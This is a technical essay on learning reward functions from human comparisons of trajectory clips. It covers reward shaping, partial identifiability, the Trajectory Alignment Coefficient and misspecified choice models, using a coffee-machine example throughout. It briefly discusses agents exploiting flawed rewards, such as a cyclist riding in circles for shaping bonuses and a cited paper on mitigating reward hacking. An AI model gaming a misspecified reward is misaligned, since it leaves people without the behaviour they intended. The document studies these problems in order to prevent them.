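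The remaining errors are slips of notation, and correcting them gives the argument above. In the appendix, Marklund and Van Roy at one point subtract the value of the second clip's final state instead of adding it. They restate the bootstrapped return with a sum that runs one step too far, which would require an action at the final state. In the lemma that compares two clips, they condition both expectations on the first clip. In the uniqueness proof, they match a step of normalised reward 1 with the worst step instead of the best one.

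## When an inferred reward agrees with the true one

A learner that fits a person's whole ranking of clips recovers the true rewards up to scale and shift. Its reward function then ranks every lottery over infinite trajectories as the person does. Real data rarely support such a strong conclusion, and many uses don't need it. A reward function may rank policies correctly only in one environment with fixed transition probabilities, share only its optimal policies with the true reward, or agree with the person only on most comparisons in some sample.

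Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare such cases by asking which changes to a reward function leave a given object unchanged. The object can be anything computed from a reward function, such as a ranking or an optimal policy. Someone who observes only that object can't distinguish between the reward functions that produce it, but doesn't need to if they will use the reward only to compute the same object. A source of data is therefore good enough for a purpose if every change to the reward that leaves the data the same also leaves the object needed for that purpose the same.

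### Potential-based shaping

Programmers often add rewards to make an agent learn faster. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that has to travel along a row of four places to a goal. Each move along the row earns −1, and the last move, onto the goal, earns 100. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 to every forward move along the row. A forward move then earns 2 and a backward move earns −1, so the bicycle gains 1 from each round trip and does best by going back and forth forever. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point.

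The bonus does no harm if the bicycle has to pay it back when it retreats. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give each state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a trajectory, the discounted additions sum to −Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − …, and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). This *potential-based shaping* therefore lowers the return of every infinite trajectory from s₀ by the same amount. Ng and colleagues proved that it always preserves the optimal policies, and that an added reward of any other form fails to preserve them in some environment. Klassen points out that it also preserves near-optimal policies, because it shifts the value of every policy equally.

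For the coffee machine, let γ be 0.9 and let the potential be 5 when the machine is clean and 0 when it is clogged:

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| clean, brew, clean | 3 | 2.5 |
| clean, brew, clogged | 3 | −2 |
| clean, descale, clean | −3 | −3.5 |
| clogged, brew, clogged | 1 | 1 |
| clogged, descale, clean | −3 | 1.5 |

Descaling a clogged machine now gives a higher immediate reward than brewing with it, so the agent can learn that descaling is worthwhile before it gets any good coffee. The value of a clogged machine is still 14.1 under the careful policy and 10 under the lazy one.

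Shaped rewards can rank two lotteries incorrectly when they start in different states. Under the careful policy, a clean start is worth 4.9 more than a clogged one. Shaping lowers the value of the clean start by 5 without changing that of the clogged start, so the clogged start ends up worth 0.1 more.

This agrees with a theorem of Skalse and colleagues that, at a fixed discount factor, a ranking of lotteries determines the reward up to rescaling, shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and arbitrary changes to steps that can never occur. The alignment theorem lets trajectories start anywhere and contain any step, so the potential must be a constant k. Shaping then adds −(1 − γ)k to every reward, so only scale and shift remain undetermined.

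### Rewards that fit one environment

The shaping formula uses the state s′ that actually follows. A reward function that depends only on the state and action, like the office's table, can include only the *average* potential of the next state. For brewing with a clean machine, this gives ¾ × 2.5 + ¼ × (−2) = 1.375. The other steps keep their shaped rewards because each has only one possible next state.

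With the original transition probabilities, averaging doesn't change any policy's value, so these rewards still rank all policies correctly from each starting state, but they don't rank all lotteries correctly. For example, a trajectory in which the machine stays clean through endless brewing has a true return of 30. One in which it starts clean, clogs after every brew and needs descaling every other morning has a true return of 1.6. Under the averaged rewards, their returns are 13.75 and 14.3, so the worse trajectory ranks higher.

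That matters if the environment changes. Suppose the office moves to an area with harder water, where brewing clogs a clean machine with probability 3/4 instead of 1/4. The table gives the value of a clogged machine under each set of rewards:

| Water and policy | True rewards | Shaped by actual next state | Shaped by average next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, careful | 14.1 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Soft, lazy | 10 | 10 | 10 |
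| Hard, careful | 2.2 | 2.2 | 14.3 |
| Hard, lazy | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In hard water, descaling is no longer worthwhile, but an agent with the averaged rewards keeps doing it. Its reward for each brew with a clean machine is still based on a 3/4 chance that the machine stays clean, which makes the reward too high by 0.9 × ½ × 5 = 2.25.

Skalse and colleagues call a change *S′-redistribution* if it moves reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's expected reward. Averaging is one such change. They show that S′-redistribution can't be detected even from the exact value of every action in every state. If the data come instead from an expert who chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^{βΔ\*(s, a)}, where Δ\* is the optimal advantage, then potential-based shaping can't be detected either. A learner could therefore watch such an expert look after the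 soft-water machine forever and still not be able to tell the averaged rewards from the true ones.

The problem is worse if the inferred reward can depend on the next state. Suppose brewing with a clean machine earns −47 if it stays clean and 153 if it clogs. The average reward is 3 in soft water, as it should be, but 103 in hard water. Skalse and colleagues prove that redistribution can give an action any expected reward once its transition probabilities have changed.

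### The advantage function as a reward

Suppose we use the value function of some policy π̄ as the potential and average over next states. The shaped reward is then

Δ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_π̄(s′) − V_π̄(s).

This is the advantage of action a over following π̄ from the start. Under P, the added terms cancel in expectation as they do in ordinary shaping. For any policy π, the expected return from s with Δ as the reward is therefore

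V_π(s) − V_π̄(s).

The second term doesn't depend on π, so Δ and r rank all policies identically from each starting state. Marklund and Van Roy state this as a theorem for any γ below 1.

They then take γ to 1 and conclude, in a corollary, that the limiting advantage function expresses the person's ranking of policies under P. This holds when the policies' average rewards differ, but it can fail when they tie. Suppose brewing clogs a clean machine with probability 1/2. The careful and lazy policies both average 1 a morning, but the lazy policy's relative value is 8/3 higher from either starting state. The limiting advantages of the careful policy are 0 for brewing in either state and for descaling a clogged machine. With these as rewards, both policies earn 0 every morning, so they tie. For γ below 1, the correct advantages differ from their limits by an amount roughly proportional to 1 −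 γ. Over about 1/(1 − γ) steps, these differences add up to the lazy policy's 8/3 lead.

When π̄ is optimal, the highest advantage in every state is 0. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* shows that if the highest reward in every state is 0, no policy can have a return above 0, and an agent reaches 0 by always taking an action with reward 0. This holds for any discount factor and any transition probabilities. An agent that receives the soft-water advantages as its rewards will therefore descale a clogged machine in any water, even if it understands limescale well.

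Within one environment, though, the exact advantages make a convenient reward, because the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward. In simulations across 100 environments, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience when trained on advantages than on the true rewards, even if the advantages were estimated from 100,000 simulated preferences.

When advantages are estimated, the highest one in a state is usually not exactly 0. This does no harm if the agent just takes the action with the highest estimate. But if it treats the estimates as rewards and adds them up, the errors accumulate around loops, where the agent returns to the state it started from. If a loop has a positive total, it is worth continuing forever, and if every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the task. Either can be a mistake, depending on whether the task should end.

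Knox and colleagues compared the two uses of the estimates in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, with 10 to 1,000 simulated preferences per run. The two uses performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total, together with whether the optimal policy ended the task, predicted which use would do better. In the other two, both uses were close to optimal.

### The right best policy and the wrong runner-up

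A reward function can have the right optimal policy and still rank other policies incorrectly. Suppose an inferred reward for the coffee machine matches the true one except that it gives bad coffee −10 instead of 1. The careful policy never makes bad coffee, so it keeps its average of 1.8 and stays optimal. The lazy policy's average falls from 1 to −10, so it wrongly ranks below the policy of descaling every morning, which averages −3.

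Skalse and colleagues describe all the changes to a reward that preserve the set of optimal policies. You can choose any number Ψ(s) for each state s, then set the rewards so that the expected reward plus the discounted Ψ of the next state equals Ψ(s) for each optimal action and is less than Ψ(s) for every other action. The gap can be any size, so knowing which policies are optimal doesn't let you infer much about how bad the alternatives are.

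Learning algorithms often aren't guaranteed to find an optimal policy, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to preserve the whole ranking of policies. If the agent with the faulty reward never discovers the careful policy, it will prefer descaling every morning to always brewing, and the office will get no coffee.

### Scoring a reward on a sample

These comparisons all require the true reward, which designers usually don't have. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduces a measure that needs only a person's preferences, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. The person compares some pairs of trajectories or lotteries, and the designer checks how a reward function and discount factor rank the same pairs. The score is a standard measure of rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b:

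(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the two rankings order the same way, and Q is the number they order in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In the paper's example, a self-driving car can complete its journey (return 10), stay parked (0) or crash (−50). A fourth option is a lottery with a 90% chance of completing the journey and a 10% chance of crashing. Its expected return is 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, but a person would probably rather stay parked. The person and the reward function agree on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

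The coffee machine shows how little a middling score reveals. From a clogged start at γ = 0.9, the true ranking is careful, lazy, always descale. Three faulty reward functions score as follows:

| Reward function | Its ranking | Score | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, but −10 for bad coffee | careful, always descale, lazy | 0.33 | careful |
| true, but 3 for bad coffee | lazy, careful, always descale | 0.33 | lazy |
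| 1 for good coffee, 0 for the rest | careful, then a tie | 0.82 | careful |

The first two have the same score, but only one of them leads to clean machines. A reward function with the right optimal policy can therefore have an unexpectedly low score, so a low score alone doesn't show that the agent will behave badly.

A score of 1 also doesn't show that an agent trained on the reward will behave well. Suppose we test the reward function that assigns 3 to bad coffee, using only trajectories in which the agent descales the machine as soon as it clogs. Nobody drinks bad coffee in these trajectories, so the faulty and true reward functions give identical returns. The score is 1 however many of these trajectories we sample, yet an agent trained on the faulty reward will never descale the machine.

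The paper therefore recommends varied trajectories, for example from agents partly trained on different reward functions. In its test environment, scores from samples of 12 such trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200, and for samples of 100 the correlation was 0.98. The trajectories in each pair should also share a starting state, or at least a distribution of starting states, because otherwise potential-based shaping can change the score.

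Agreement on every pair of single trajectories may not be enough when chance is involved, because the ranking of outcomes doesn't determine the ranking of lotteries over them. Skalse and colleagues note that noiseless comparisons can be insufficient for this reason. The alignment theorem avoids this problem by using long clips, and a designer using the coefficient can add lotteries to the sample.

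### Using the score to design and learn rewards

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* also tested whether the coefficient helps people choose reward functions. Eleven people with reinforcement learning experience worked on a grid world in which an agent must keep itself fed but can't eat while thirsty. They saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and then chose between pairs of reward functions. They chose the one that produced better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficients, and 95% when a plot of the two rankings was added. On a seven-point scale, they rated the mental workload 3.19 with the reward functions alone, 1.96 with the coefficients, and 1.83 with the plot as well.

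The researchers calculated the "expert" preferences in this study by ranking the trajectories with the same measure they later used to judge the agents. The study therefore doesn't show how well the coefficient works when an expert's preferences are inconsistent or mistaken.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* used a human expert and a harder task. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. All could see the returns of the clips the expert had compared, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five (p = 0.042). The six also had about 30% lower mental workload. The 20% average has a standard error of 20 percentage points, so one of the five people's agents must have landed on the pad nearly every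 time and the others' almost never. The groups are too small to say how large the benefit is.

Even with the coefficient, people adjusted their weights 44 times on average, so the same paper turns the coefficient into a training objective. Counting agreements gives an algorithm no indication of which way to adjust the rewards. *Soft-TAC* replaces the count with a smooth function and maximises the average of

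y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends. As α grows, the average approaches the coefficient itself, provided there are no ties.

The usual cross-entropy loss has a large gradient on pairs that the model gets badly wrong, while Soft-TAC's gradient on them is close to zero. The small gradient helps if those labels are errors, but it is a drawback if they are the only evidence that the person cares about something the reward function leaves out.

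In the landing task and two simulated robot tasks, Soft-TAC did somewhat better on average than cross-entropy, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest gain came in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where both methods learned a single weight, for progress along the track, from 1,429 comparisons that favoured faster laps. Cross-entropy learned a weight of 0.5 and produced an agent that averaged 277.7 seconds a lap, while Soft-TAC learned a weight of 7.0 and produced one that averaged 270.7 seconds.

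The paper proves that, for error-free data and in the limit of large α, the reward functions that minimise the Soft-TAC loss are exactly those that agree with every comparison in the data, if any exist. It calls these reward functions "human-aligned", a much weaker use of the term than in Marklund and Van Roy's theorem, since the reward function that gives bad coffee 3 would qualify on the sample without any bad coffee. The appendix separately defines the reward functions that agree with the whole population of comparisons from which the data came, but even those can be wrong about trajectories that the population doesn't include.

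### When the agent knows more than the person

If a designer will use a reward function in one known environment, with an algorithm that reliably finds the best policy, the reward function only needs to make the right policies optimal. If the algorithm may stop short of the best policy, how the reward function ranks the other policies also matters.

Neither is enough when the agent understands the environment better than the person who supplied the preferences. Such an agent plans with transition probabilities that the person doesn't know and may think impossible. The designer can't predict these probabilities, so the reward function has to rank policies correctly under whatever probabilities the agent discovers. Ranking all lotteries correctly guarantees this. Because an agent can't choose its starting state, it is enough to rank lotteries correctly when they share a starting state, so shaping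 by the actual next state remains safe.

Tests in the familiar environment can't confirm that a reward function meets this standard. In soft water, the averaged rewards would score 1 on any sample of policies from the same starting state, but an agent using them would keep descaling in hard water even after measuring the water correctly. If its rewards matched the true ones up to scale and shift, the agent would stop descaling after the same measurement, and stopping would raise the value of a clogged machine from 2.2 to 10.

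## Which comparisons reveal the reward

The alignment theorem assumes we know a person's whole ranking of clips, but a learner has only a finite list of that person's choices, often between short clips from one real environment. Whether those choices reveal the reward depends on where the clips start and end, how long they are, and how the person makes mistakes.

### Every pair, including the impossible ones

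There are infinitely many pairs of clips, and Marklund and Van Roy suppose that the learner samples them so that each pair comes up infinitely often. The person may make mistakes, provided that they pick the clip they prefer more than half the time and are equally likely to pick either clip when indifferent. Repeated showings then average out the mistakes, but this can be slow. If someone picks the clip they prefer 55% of the time, it takes about 400 showings of the pair for that rate to be two standard errors above 50%.

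The uniqueness proof also relies on clips that cannot occur in the real environment, such as one in which the agent descales the coffee machine on twenty mornings in a row and finds it clogged every time. Such a clip can't be recorded, so someone would have to animate it to show it to the office manager.

Possible clips are sometimes enough. Suppose two clips both start and end with a clogged machine. In one, the agent brews three bad coffees. In the other, it descales and then brews two good coffees, and the machine clogs after the second. The clips have the same length and the same final state, so the manager's beliefs about the future cancel. Both totals are 3, so she is indifferent, which gives

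3 r(bad coffee) = r(descaling) + 2 r(good coffee).

Bad coffee therefore lies two-thirds of the way from descaling to good coffee. Other environments may not have such well-matched clips, and the theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the person ranks everything.

### Long clips or measured hesitation

The uniqueness proof uses long clips in place of the lotteries of classical utility theory. Marklund and Van Roy explain that an infinite trajectory acts like a lottery whose probabilities are the long-run frequencies of its steps, and a long clip approximates such a trajectory.

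Longer clips give a more precise estimate of the reward. Suppose we rescale rewards so that descaling gets 0 and good coffee gets 1. By comparing a clip of N bad coffees with N-step clips that mix good coffees and descalings, a learner can place the reward of bad coffee between two neighbouring multiples of 1/N. With ten-step clips, it learns that the reward is between 0.6 and 0.7. With hundred-step clips, the range shrinks to 0.66–0.67, but the manager has to watch a hundred mornings in each clip.

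The logistic formula gets the same information from short clips, because the frequency of a choice reveals the gap between two scores. Two pairs of one-morning clips are enough here:

| Preferred clip | Other clip | Chosen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean, brew, clogged | clogged, brew, clogged | 88% | 2 |
| clean, brew, clean | clogged, descale, clean | 99.75% | 6 |

Each pair shares a final state, so the gaps are differences in reward. Bad coffee has a reward 2 below good coffee's, and descaling has a reward 6 below good coffee's, so bad coffee is again two-thirds of the way from descaling to good coffee.

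Large gaps are harder to measure than small ones. After 1,000 showings of each pair, the standard error is about 0.1 for the first gap and 0.6 for the second, because the manager picks the descaling clip only two or three times in 1,000.

The shortcut also depends on the formula being right. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results for noisy comparisons rely heavily on the exact form of the noise. Suppose the manager's log-odds equal the square root of the gap. She then makes the two choices 80% and 92% of the time. A learner that assumes the logistic formula infers gaps of 1.41 and 2.45, so it places bad coffee 42% of the way up instead of 67%. Comparing long clips would avoid this error, since that method requires only that she usually picks the clip she prefers.

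### What partial return and regret reveal

Skalse and colleagues show that if people judge clips by partial return and choose by the logistic formula, unlimited comparisons of all possible clips determine the reward of every possible step, including its scale and shift. The scale and shift are determined because some comparisons are between a single step and an empty clip. Without noise in the choices, the same comparisons never determine the scale. In some environments, they reveal only the order of the single-step rewards and which of them are zero.

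Knox and colleagues use a different test, in which a learner has unlimited data on choices between all pairs of clips of some fixed length. A choice model is *identifiable* if, for every environment and every clip length, every combination of reward function and discount factor that best fits the choices has the same optimal policies as the true combination.

Preferences based on regret determine the optimal policies, with or without noise. The top-ranked clips are those with no regret, so they show which actions are optimal in each state.

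Partial return fails in three situations. The first is noiseless choice. The gamble with a prize of 9 or 11 is one of Knox and colleagues' counterexamples, since the order of the outcomes doesn't reveal whether the gamble is worthwhile. Another of their counterexamples involves no chance. Suppose an agent can leave a building by jumping out of a window, for a reward of −10, or by walking down two flights of stairs. Whether the reward for each flight is −4 or −6, a flight is better than the jump in a comparison of one-step clips. But the total reward for the stairs is −8 in the first case and −12 in the second, so the agent should take the stairs in the first case and jump in the second. Two-step clips would distinguish these two cases, but for any fixed clip length, a longer staircase causes the same problem.

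The second situation is a task that can end at different times, because choices between clips of equal length don't reveal the shift that decides whether the agent should finish. In the third, every clip has a single step, so the discount factor doesn't affect the score. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known uses of this method, in training language models, treat each response as a single step.

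Regret passes only a limited test. The learned reward only has to give the right optimal policies in the environment where the choices were made, and the test assumes that the person judges actions correctly there. Like an expert's actions, regret judgements can't distinguish a reward from its shaped versions, so a learner could still end up with the averaged soft-water rewards.

### When reward and value can trade places

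The bootstrapped return contains a second unknown, the person's value function V, and some data can't separate it from the reward. Take a deterministic environment, where action a in state s always leads to the same state s′. Give each state a number φ(s), and make two replacements:

r(s, a) → r(s, a) + φ(s) − φ(s′)

V(s) → V(s) + φ(s)

The additions to the rewards along a clip sum to φ(s₀) − φ(s_T), and the new value of the final state adds φ(s_T). Each clip's score therefore rises by φ(s₀). If all the clips start in the same state, the differences between their scores don't change, so the choices don't either.

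The row of seven cells with a treasure in the last one shows what can go wrong. A person who knows that both ends are walls gives cell c a value of c + 3. If φ = −V, the new value is 0 everywhere. The new reward is 0 for moving right or collecting the treasure, −2 for moving left, and −1 for bumping into the left wall.

| Clip from cell 2 | Original reward + value | New reward + value |
|---|---|---|
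| no steps | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| left | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 0 = −2 |
| right, right | −2 + 7 = 5 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| right, left | −2 + 5 = 3 | −2 + 0 = −2 |

The original pair describes someone who wants the treasure soon and knows where the walls are, while the new pair describes someone who dislikes moving left and expects nothing after the clip. Each clip from cell 2 has scores under the two pairs that differ by the same amount, 5, so we can't tell these people apart from their choices between those clips.

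An agent trained on either reward walks right and collects the treasure. But if someone opens a passage from cell 1 to cell 7, the true return from cell 2 is 8 through the passage and 5 the long way round. Under the new reward, those returns are −3 and 0. An agent trained on the new reward therefore takes the long way even if it knows about the passage, because that reward incorporates the person's belief that there is a wall.

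Comparing clips with different starting states can expose the mistake. If one clip is the other without its first step, both end in the same state and differ only in that step, so the longer clip's score minus the shorter clip's score is the reward for that step. For example, (2, right, 3, right, 4) scores 5 and (3, right, 4) scores 6, so the reward for moving right from cell 2 is −1. Someone with this reward picks the longer clip 27% of the time. If the reward were 0, they would pick it half the time.

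If choices are logistic, comparisons between possible clips of various lengths from every state therefore determine every reward. A ranking without noise is less informative. A tie between clips from two starting states shows that φ is the same at both states, but without ties the ranking only limits how much φ can differ between them.

Varied starts don't help if every clip has just one step. In a deterministic environment, the learner then sees only the sum r(s, a) + V(s′), and any split of that sum between reward and value fits the comparisons equally well. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, rewards depend only on the state, so two one-step clips from the same state contain the same reward. The choice between them then depends entirely on V and carries no information about r.

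The problem is easier when transitions are random. In the clips (clean, brew, clean) and (clean, brew, clogged), the agent takes the same action in the same state, so the rewards are equal and a choice between the clips reveals a difference in V. More generally, the two replacements work only if φ has the same value at every state an action can lead to from a given state. For the coffee machine, φ must therefore be constant, because brewing with a clean machine can leave it clean or clogged. If the reward could also depend on the next state, φ would again be unconstrained.

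### People who judge the starting point too

If people also judge the starting state, as players of the delivery game did, the score needs an extra term U(s₀). This term makes the reward ambiguous again, because if we also replace U by U − φ, every score stays the same whatever state the clip starts in. Cutting off the first step no longer isolates its reward either, because the difference in scores now includes U(s) − U(s′).

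One remedy is to assume that U = −cV for some fixed number c. If c is known and isn't 1, the replacements preserve this relation only when φ is constant, so the reward can be recovered again. If c = 1, the score is the negative of regret in a deterministic environment, and φ can be any function. If c is unknown, φ can still be any constant multiple of V plus a constant, as long as V + φ doesn't vanish. The learner might then mix some of the person's expectations into the reward and still fit the comparisons equally well.

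An experimenter who teaches people the rewards can measure c. In the delivery game, the fitted weights on the starting and final values give c = 0.53/0.94, or about 0.56. A learner could use that figure in other tasks only if people weigh the starting state the same way there, which nobody has shown.

### Two beliefs on a five-by-five grid

Marklund and Van Roy tested their model on two simulated people who want a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid and stay there. The true reward is 1 in that corner and 0 elsewhere. Both expect the robot to move closer to the goal with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise stay put. They disagree only about the walls. The first thinks the robot can't pass through them, and the second thinks it can leave on one side and reappear on the other.

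Their values are very different. Both expect a long-run average reward of 1, so each step spent away from the goal earns 1 less than the average, and getting one cell closer takes 1/0.9 = 1.11 steps. For the first person, the bottom left corner is eight moves from the goal and has a value of −8.9. The second person thinks it is two moves away and values it at −2.2.

The clips were random walks of length 3 that started anywhere on the grid. A robot that tried to leave the grid stayed where it was, so no clip showed it passing through a wall. Each simulated person chose by the logistic formula, using their own bootstrapped returns. To make the task harder, Marklund and Van Roy removed all pairs of clips that ended in the same cell. The learner then estimated a separate reward and value for each cell, without knowing what either person believed.

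It recovered the shared reward from both people's choices. After the estimates were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square error fell to 0.1 at roughly 15,000 choices, which is a lot for 25 cells. Someone who made a choice every ten seconds would need about 42 hours to make that many, and the whole delivery-game analysis used only 1,812 human choices. Most pairs provide little information about this reward because a randomly sampled state is the goal only one time in 25.

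Learning slowed as Marklund and Van Roy multiplied the first person's values by 2, 4 and 8. The logistic formula suggests that this happened because the final state determined nearly every choice, so differences in reward rarely affected which clip the person picked. With a factor of 8, neighbouring cells differ in value by up to 8.9. At that difference, if two clips are otherwise equal, the person picks the one that ends a cell further from the goal only about once in 7,000 showings.

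When all clips ended in the same state, the values cancelled and learning was faster, especially with the larger factors. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) matches the starting states as well. It compares full trajectories and labels them by total reward, so that its simulated experiments test the repair method rather than the choice model. Comparing full trajectories makes it harder to work out which steps account for a preference. Matching both ends also leaves φ undetermined in a deterministic environment, because φ adds the same amount to both totals. For learning the reward itself, it is better to match the final states and vary the starting states.

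The choices in the grid experiment were simulated from the same model that the learner fitted. The simulated people had fixed beliefs, used the same states as the learner and made the kind of errors the formula assumes. The results therefore show that an ordinary algorithm can separate goals from beliefs when the model is true, but they provide no evidence that real people choose this way.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

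*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a person's goals from what they do, without asking them to compare clips. Economists have a similar method called dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both. Both methods face the problem that many combinations of goals and beliefs lead to the same behaviour.

If we watch someone look after the coffee machine for long enough, we learn only two numbers: how often they brew when it is clean and how often they brew when it is clogged. An explanation of that behaviour involves nine numbers, which are four rewards, a discount factor and four beliefs about how likely each action is to leave the machine clean.

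Researchers add assumptions to narrow down the reward. According to Rawat and Rust, economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, that the discount factor is known, and that one action in each state has a known reward. If that last assumption is wrong, the model can fit behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do when circumstances change. Researchers can also assume the reward and infer people's beliefs. One study assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game and inferred what they believe about the effects of different serves.

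Observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine their rewards up to a constant, but this assumes a particular model of how goals lead to actions. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that if people discount the future non-exponentially, as psychologists think they do, their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough to find the right optimal policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives exact conditions for how far behaviour may depart from the standard models before the inferred reward is wrong.

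In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) assume nothing about how rational the person is. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. Every reward function is then compatible with every policy, because some planner turns that reward function into that policy.

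Suppose a manager always descales her coffee machine when it's clogged and brews when it's clean. She may want good coffee and plan well. She may also enjoy exactly these actions for their own sake and never think ahead, hate them and always do what she likes least, or want nothing and act out of habit. More observations, even from other environments, can't decide between these explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the strange explanations are among the simplest, so a preference for simplicity won't rule them out. A short program can construct each of them from a description of the manager's policy, whereas a realistic explanation has to specify her biases in detail, including how strong each one is and when it applies. Reversing both the reward and the planner in an explanation also gives another that is about as simple but has the opposite goals. They conclude that inferring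 a reward requires *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about people's goals or rationality that observation alone can't supply.

Choices between clips are behaviour too, so the same argument applies to them. If we reverse the sign of every reward and value and suppose that the manager always picks the clip she likes less, we predict the same choices. The alignment theorem excludes this explanation only because it assumes that people usually choose what they prefer. That is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, as are the theorem's two axioms, reward representation and alignment.

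The theorem does not assume that the person plans well. A manager who thinks descaling never works will never descale, so someone who watched her might conclude that she doesn't mind bad coffee. But if she compares two clips that end with a clogged machine, she will prefer the one with good coffee. Clips show outcomes as well as actions, so the person comparing them only has to recognise whether an outcome is good. Marklund and Van Roy emphasise this difference between watching what someone does and asking her to compare clips.

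The theorem does not cover biases that affect the comparison itself. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. If something equally irrelevant, such as which clip comes first, affects choices between clips, the learner may attribute its effect to r or V.

### Learned features and pooled judgements

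The theorem assumes a finite list of states, whereas modern reward models describe their inputs with learned features. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that richer features can have a drawback when the data combine choices from many people. Suppose a group chooses response A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. No reward can reproduce all three results, because each preferred response would need a higher score than the other, but the three score differences around the cycle must add up to 0.

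A reward model's excess loss is the amount by which its cross-entropy loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. Part of it comes from features that fail to distinguish responses, and this part shrinks as the features get richer. The rest comes from disagreements that no single reward can fit, and it tends to grow as richer features reveal more of them. In experiments with synthetic data and with real judgements of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total excess loss was often lowest for features of intermediate richness.

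Richer features can't raise the best achievable loss if they include everything in the coarser ones, because any reward built on the coarser features can also be built on the richer ones. In the cycle above, features that are the same for A and C give an excess loss of 0.057 for each pair of different responses. Features that distinguish all three responses give the same total, since the best reward still predicts 50% for every pair. The loss only moves from one part of the split to the other. Any increase in the total must come from how the model was fitted or from limited data.

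If one person chooses by bootstrapped return, their preferences contain no cycles. When the features distinguish every clip, the model can match that person's choice probabilities exactly, so the argument places no new limit on the alignment theorem. Features that merge states with different rewards are still a problem, just as a learner that doesn't record which coffee hopper the agent used can't represent the manager's goal.

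Pooling does matter when people have different beliefs. Nora and Tom share a goal, but each needs their own V. If a learner fits a single V to both, there may be no pair (r, V) that explains all their choices. Comparing clips of equal length that end in the same state avoids this problem. Nora and Tom then choose with the same probabilities if their rewards have the same scale.

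## How a wrong model of choice produces a misaligned reward

The alignment theorem applies to a learner that fits the right formula. If a person scores clips in one way and the learner assumes another, even unlimited data can lead to the wrong reward function. Marklund and Van Roy consider every combination of the three scores: partial return (the rewards in the clip), cumulative advantage (the quality of its decisions) and bootstrapped return (the rewards plus the value of the final state). The table shows whether the learned reward is aligned:

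| The person judges by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| partial return | yes | no | yes |
| cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | in this environment | in this environment | in this environment |
| cumulative advantage, wrong beliefs | no | no | no |
| bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

"In this environment" means that the learned reward ranks policies correctly under the real transition probabilities, but not necessarily under others. In the case where people judge by cumulative advantage, Marklund and Van Roy assume that the learner knows the real probabilities.

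### People who judge by totals

A partial return is a bootstrapped return in which every state has value 0. A learner that assumes bootstrapped returns can therefore fit the choices of someone who judges clips by their total reward, and it recovers that person's rewards if the clips are varied enough to separate reward from value.

A learner that assumes cumulative advantage can infer a misaligned reward. For example, an agent might be in a good state or a bad state, and at each step it can stay or move to the other state. In the good state, staying earns −0.1 and moving earns 0. In the bad state, both actions earn −1. The best policy is to stay in the good state.

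Suppose a person compares one-step clips that start in the same state. In the good state, moving has the higher total reward, so they choose it 52% of the time. In the bad state, they choose each action half the time. A learner that treats these choices as judgements of decisions can fit them perfectly by giving staying in the good state an advantage of −0.1 and everything else an advantage of 0. Under this fit, moving is the best decision in the good state. An agent that follows it leaves the good state and then averages a reward of −0.5 per step if it keeps moving, or −1 if it stays in the bad state.

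Marklund and Van Roy draw the one-step clips uniformly from both states, and with that data the example doesn't quite produce the failure. The person also compares steps in the good state with steps in the bad state, and usually prefers those in the good state. These choices push the estimated advantages in the good state upward, but an advantage can't exceed 0. The best fit therefore gives both actions in the good state an advantage of 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer either. The failure returns if the person only compares clips that start in the same state.

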